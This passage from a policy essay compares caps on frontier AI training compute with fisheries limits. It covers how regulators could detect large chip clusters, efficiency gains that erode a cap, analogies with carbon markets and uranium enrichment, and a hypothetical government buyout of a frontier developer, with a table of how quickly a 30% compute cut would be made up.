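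Large clusters are easy to find. The statistician William Fithian says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that chips leave long paper trails because businesses declare expensive equipment to save tax. He says that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and that a company could hardly pass off that much computing as other work.

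*We need a hardware moratorium now*, another LessWrong post, argues the opposite, that a data centre is easy to hide but a chip factory is not. Fithian's argument holds for runs as large as Astra's, but it weakens as training methods improve. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer could match Astra after five years with about 400 chips, running for as long as Astra's training took. At 1.57× a year, it would need about 10,000.

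Regulators also have to measure how efficiently developers use their compute. Unlike fisheries scientists, who cannot count the fish, regulators can test a model directly. OpenAI recently proposed that developers share their base models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to inform common safety standards.

Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. But perplexity does not reflect anything done after pre-training. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would have captured very little of the progress between them.

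Inspections of AI training can also reveal secrets, which fishing inspections rarely do. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The article predicts the same difficulty in monitoring training runs, because each extra check that reassures one country may expose something valuable to the other.

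### Whether a failure can be undone

If a fishing limit fails, the government can cut fishing further and give the fish time to breed, though recovery may be slow and some stocks may not recover. If somebody trains a dangerous model under a cap that was too loose, tightening the cap does not remove that model. An AI regulator therefore has to set the limit low enough in advance, whereas a fisheries manager can learn from moderate mistakes.

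Lifting a cap has risks too. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines "overhang" as how quickly leading laboratories could raise their systems' capabilities if they were free to, especially by using more compute. It asks whether a laboratory that stops enlarging its training runs and later resumes would return to its old rate of progress or jump to where it would have been without the pause. Efficiency gains found under the cap make a jump more likely, because the first large run afterwards would use all of them at once. In fishing, by contrast, the recovered stock is a benefit of the limit, and managers can reopen the fishery gradually.

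### Comparisons with carbon, coal and uranium

There seems to be no published comparison of compute caps with fishing limits. Writers who have compared compute with other resources disagree mainly about whether efficiency gains are a problem.

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a ceiling on total compute, with permits that companies can trade. A developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. The European Union's carbon market issued too many permits at first, and prices crashed. Regulators then tightened the ceiling, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47%. British Columbia's salmon fishery also began with too many licences, and the carbon market shows that a government can correct that problem.

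The comparison fails for efficiency gains, which Christoph does not discuss. A steelmaker that emits less carbon per tonne of steel has done what the regulator wanted, because the carbon itself does the harm, whereas a developer that needs less compute per unit of capability has made the compute cap less effective. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", but the problems he lists are defining which runs count, developers splitting runs to stay below a threshold, and government surveillance. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market whose purpose is to improve efficiency. It calculates that companies would use fewer FLOP, and presents this as a benefit because AI would be less wasteful and cheaper to enter. A government could reasonably adopt that scheme to save electricity, but it would not hold back dangerous capabilities.

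Others draw on the economist William Jevons, who observed in 1865 that better steam engines increased Britain's use of coal by making it worth burning for more purposes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies this rebound effect to computing, and says it requires both better efficiency and demand that responds strongly to the lower cost. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI to make evaluations, warns against treating the effect as a law, because it also depends on substitutes, other costs and which activity one measures.

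Rebound explains why developers usually use efficiency gains to train more capable models instead of using less compute. Irrigation is the closest case in the farming evidence, because farmers with better equipment rarely used less water.

*What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, compares training with uranium enrichment because both put a key input through a long, expensive process that inspectors may be able to monitor. *Beyond the Threshold* is more pessimistic, citing DeepSeek-R1 as proof of an "efficiency substitution" problem that governments cannot solve by moving thresholds.

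That goes too far for a cap. A regulator can keep lowering a cap as long as dangerous training needs a cluster that inspectors can find, much as fisheries managers can cut days at sea to offset gains in fishing efficiency. But the fishing record partly supports the pessimists, because managers often failed to make the small yearly cuts that those gains required, and an AI cap would need far larger ones.

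### A buyout of a frontier developer

A fishing buyout pays owners to leave and, in the stricter schemes, makes them scrap the boat. No government or company seems to have proposed this for a frontier AI developer, so the case is hypothetical. Some real proposals and deals resemble parts of it:

- **Government shares.** American officials have held early talks with AI companies about buying shares in them, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. The idea has critics, including the Trump administration's former AI adviser, David Sacks, as reported by Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Buying shares would give the government a say, but it would not retire any chips.
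- **Company takeovers.** Nvidia bought the inference unit of the chip designer Groq for $20 billion in December 2025. In March it unveiled a system that combines Groq's processors with its own, according to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*. The purchase gave the technology a new owner instead of retiring it.
- **Incentives to change research.** Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would have the government encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. This is the nearest proposal to paying a developer to withdraw.
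- **Phasing out chips.** More than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in October. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and make chips that can only run them. The existing training chips would then go out of use, as scrapped boats do. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group write that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training efficiency improves.

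#### How long a 30% cut would last

Suppose a buyout removed 30% of the compute used for frontier training. If efficiency improves by a factor of m each year, the remaining developers return to the old total of effective compute after

years = ln(1 / 0.7) / ln m

The table also shows how large a single cut would have to be to last a year.

| Yearly improvement | Time to make up a 30% cut | Cut that lasts one year |
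|---|---|---|
| 3% (typical fishing fleet) | 12 years | 3% |
| 1.57× (small experiments at fixed compute) | 9 to 10 months | 36% |
| 1.9× (13-month doubling) | under 7 months | 47% |
| 3× (2024 estimate) | about 4 months | 67% |
| 10× (best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*) | about 2 months | 90% |

The 13-month doubling is Forethought's figure for compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues themselves put the total gain at low compute between 2012 and 2023 at less than 100×, not counting better data. That is a doubling every 20 months at the fastest, so developers would take at least ten months to make up the cut. The study behind the 3× rate found that the compute needed halved every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. At those rates, developers would make up the cut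 in two and a half to seven months.

These times assume that the gains do not slow, but a slowdown would make little difference to a cut of this size. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, freezing experimental compute lengthens the four months to about five at most, because the gains slow only gradually, over years. If the remaining developers instead kept quadrupling their training compute every year, they would make up the loss in less than two months.

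At 3× a year, the buyout would still leave the industry about four months behind where it would otherwise have been. Even that may overstate the benefit, because the calculation adds up everyone's compute. A total makes sense for fishing, where stocks depend on the whole catch and every boat that leaves helps a little, but the danger from AI depends more on the most capable model.

If five developers have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of the compute, and their largest runs are in the same proportions, a government that buys out the largest developer shrinks the biggest run by a sixth. Methods that become 3× more efficient each year make up that loss in two months. Buying out the developers with 20% and 10% removes the same share of compute but leaves the biggest run unchanged. Buying out one developer also leaves the biggest run unchanged when several already train at a legal cap, because the others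 still train at the cap.

Much deeper cuts are conceivable in AI than in fishing, because people could keep using existing models if all frontier training stopped, whereas a 99% cut in a fishery's catch would remove nearly all the food it supplies. Developers would need about four years to make up a 99% cut in training compute if efficiency improved 3× a year, and about ten years at 1.57×. The AI Futures Project describes a temporary pause in which companies must spend all their compute on serving outside customers. It warns that they might generate training data in advance and that engineers would continue to make finished models cheaper to run.

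#### Chips, staff and weights

The government would have to decide what to do with the developer's chips. If it sold them without restrictions, a rival could buy them and undo the cut. If the developer rented its chips from a cloud company, the buyout would only end the lease, and the cloud company could rent them to someone else.

British Columbia resold the boats it bought but barred them from the province's fisheries. A government that bought chips could similarly resell them on condition that they only run existing models, but inspectors would have to check that buyers complied. *After the AI Crash* (2026) suggests that Congress turn data centres stranded by a financial crash into a public cloud that also supports research. Chips from a buyout could also be used in a public cloud, though researchers might then use them for the experiments that produce efficiency gains.

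A government could pay researchers to stay out of frontier AI, as Washington State paid owners to keep boats out of its salmon fishery. This would be harder with researchers than with boats, because the government would have to reach agreements with a whole workforce, and researchers it paid to stay out could still talk to people working for rival developers.

Model weights have no counterpart in fishing. The government could delete them, which would remove the risk of theft but also take a product away from its users. If the government sold or published them, other developers could build on the model without paying for the training.

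#### Which of the four offsets would apply

In a buyout, the weakest developers would probably sell first, because a company that was falling behind would accept a lower price than the leader. Buying it out would remove compute without lowering the frontier. Ranking bids by past revenue helped in the Pacific groundfish buyout, but it would achieve little with only about five developers to choose from.

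Idle licences would matter if the government limited the number of developers but not their compute. A licensed company that used most of its chips to serve customers could switch them to training. A binding cap on each developer's total training compute would prevent this.

Sellers who returned to the industry would be less of a problem in AI than in New England fishing, where former owners bought new boats with the buyout money. Founders who started again would need a licence and many chips, and a government could refuse both. But their former staff could join a competitor.

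Higher profits would probably cause the most trouble. The bought-out company's customers would move to the remaining developers, which could spend the extra revenue on researchers, data and experiments. A cap on single runs would allow all of that spending.

The price of a buyout would be another obstacle. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the American government might control AI, puts private funding for the frontier industry at more than $1 trillion and considers a full government takeover unlikely. That sum is over 2,000 times what the OECD countries spent on fishing buyouts in 2005. Developers who expected another buyout would also have a reason to buy more chips first, just as boat owners may invest in bigger engines to get a better price.

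A buyout would therefore need a cap on the total compute of the developers who stayed, a ban on reusing the chips for training, and some control over departing staff. The cap would achieve much of the same effect without a buyout. Payment might still help a government get the cap adopted by compensating developers for accepting it.
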